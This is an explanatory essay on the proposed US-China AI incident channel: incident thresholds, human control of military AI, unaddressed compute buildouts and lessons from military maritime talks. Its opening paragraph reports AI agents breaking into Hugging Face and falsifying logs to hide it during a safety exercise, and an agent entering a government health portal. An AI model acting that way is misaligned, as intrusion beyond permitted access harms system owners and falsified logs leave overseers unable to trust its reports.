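A series of accidents had shown the need for a channel. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had falsified logs to try to hide what they did. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

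The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A phone call would be weak evidence, because an attacker could also call and claim it was an accident. A warning sent before the victim noticed anything would be more convincing, since most attackers want to stay hidden. Sharing the agent's logs would also help, provided the agent had not falsified them.

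The agreement also left basic questions open. The fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the channel on 10 November, but according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), he did not say whether it was working yet.

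Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident had to be before one told the other. As with the alarms, if the threshold is too low, officials will have to sort through many minor faults, and if it is too high, the first call may come only after a disaster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

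A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Members of the Standing Consultative Commission had such a habit because they met on a schedule, whether or not anyone had a complaint.

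### Accidents, but not buildouts

As the two governments have described it, the channel covers accidents and perhaps attacks, but not buildouts, such as a company ordering 100,000 chips. The published wording would not require Beijing to explain a new data centre in Xinjiang, or Washington to give warning of a project like Stargate. The channel could stop Beijing from mistaking a runaway American AI agent for an attack, but it would do little to reduce the suspicion that grows as each side watches the other build.

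The dialogue could cover buildouts, since "risks" is a broad word. But the topics Bessent listed in November were testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents. Six days after his speech, the Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting chips overseas, and the two sides argued about them through public statements.

There may be little political room to go further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to think it can catch up. Chan called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Advance notice of large data centres would be a much smaller step, and it would give away few secrets because satellites can already see most of these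 sites.

The agreement Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting requires human involvement in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific military limits.

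A promise this vague will produce ambiguous cases of its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. They have not said how anyone would check. If a Chinese commander took one minute to approve a list of 500 targets that an AI system had chosen, American officials might call it a violation while Chinese officials sincerely thought he had kept the promise.

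Taiwan's United Daily News site reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue would be held on 27 November as part of the trade consultations led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Neither government seems to have published any results by early December. Tying the dialogue to trade gives it senior attention and regular meetings, but also makes it easier for a tariff dispute to interrupt safety talks.

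On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported Elbridge Colby's denial that Washington was trying to strangle China. Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, also said that Washington would insist on a favourable balance of power in Asia. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chinese officials could find Colby's words reassuring or alarming, depending on which part they believed.

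### What the two militaries already do

The closest thing the two countries have to the Standing Consultative Commission is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Under it, officers from both sides meet regularly to review how well their forces have followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Another group, on crisis communication, met in Washington in early November.

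Officers at these meetings can compare what happened with written rules, which the AI dialogue lacks. They can check whether a pilot kept a safe distance, although the two sides may dispute the measurements. Without a rule on buildouts, diplomats discussing a data centre would have nothing to measure it against. The military talks also show that such work can be slow. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

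### Agreeing on terms and levels

Scholars in both countries have done some of the groundwork for an AI version. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security. Each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese collection on how the two countries develop, use and govern AI. Its introduction says this work has steadily improved each side's understanding of the other on key issues.

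Shared terms would be most useful if the governments agreed on a response to each one. For example, an unexplained rise in a site's power use could lead to a question within days, an undeclared site could lead to a visit, and only a confirmed training run above the limit would allow the other side to resume its own. Each government would then know in advance how its rival would respond, and would be less likely to mistake a routine question for a threat. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise proposed that the September talks establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

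Agreed levels would not stop a state determined to cheat, which could keep each move just below the next level. They would also be hard to negotiate, because Washington and Beijing would have to decide how much suspicious behaviour to tolerate from each other. But that is easier to settle before an alarm than after one, when the accused state wants a high threshold and its accuser wants a low one.
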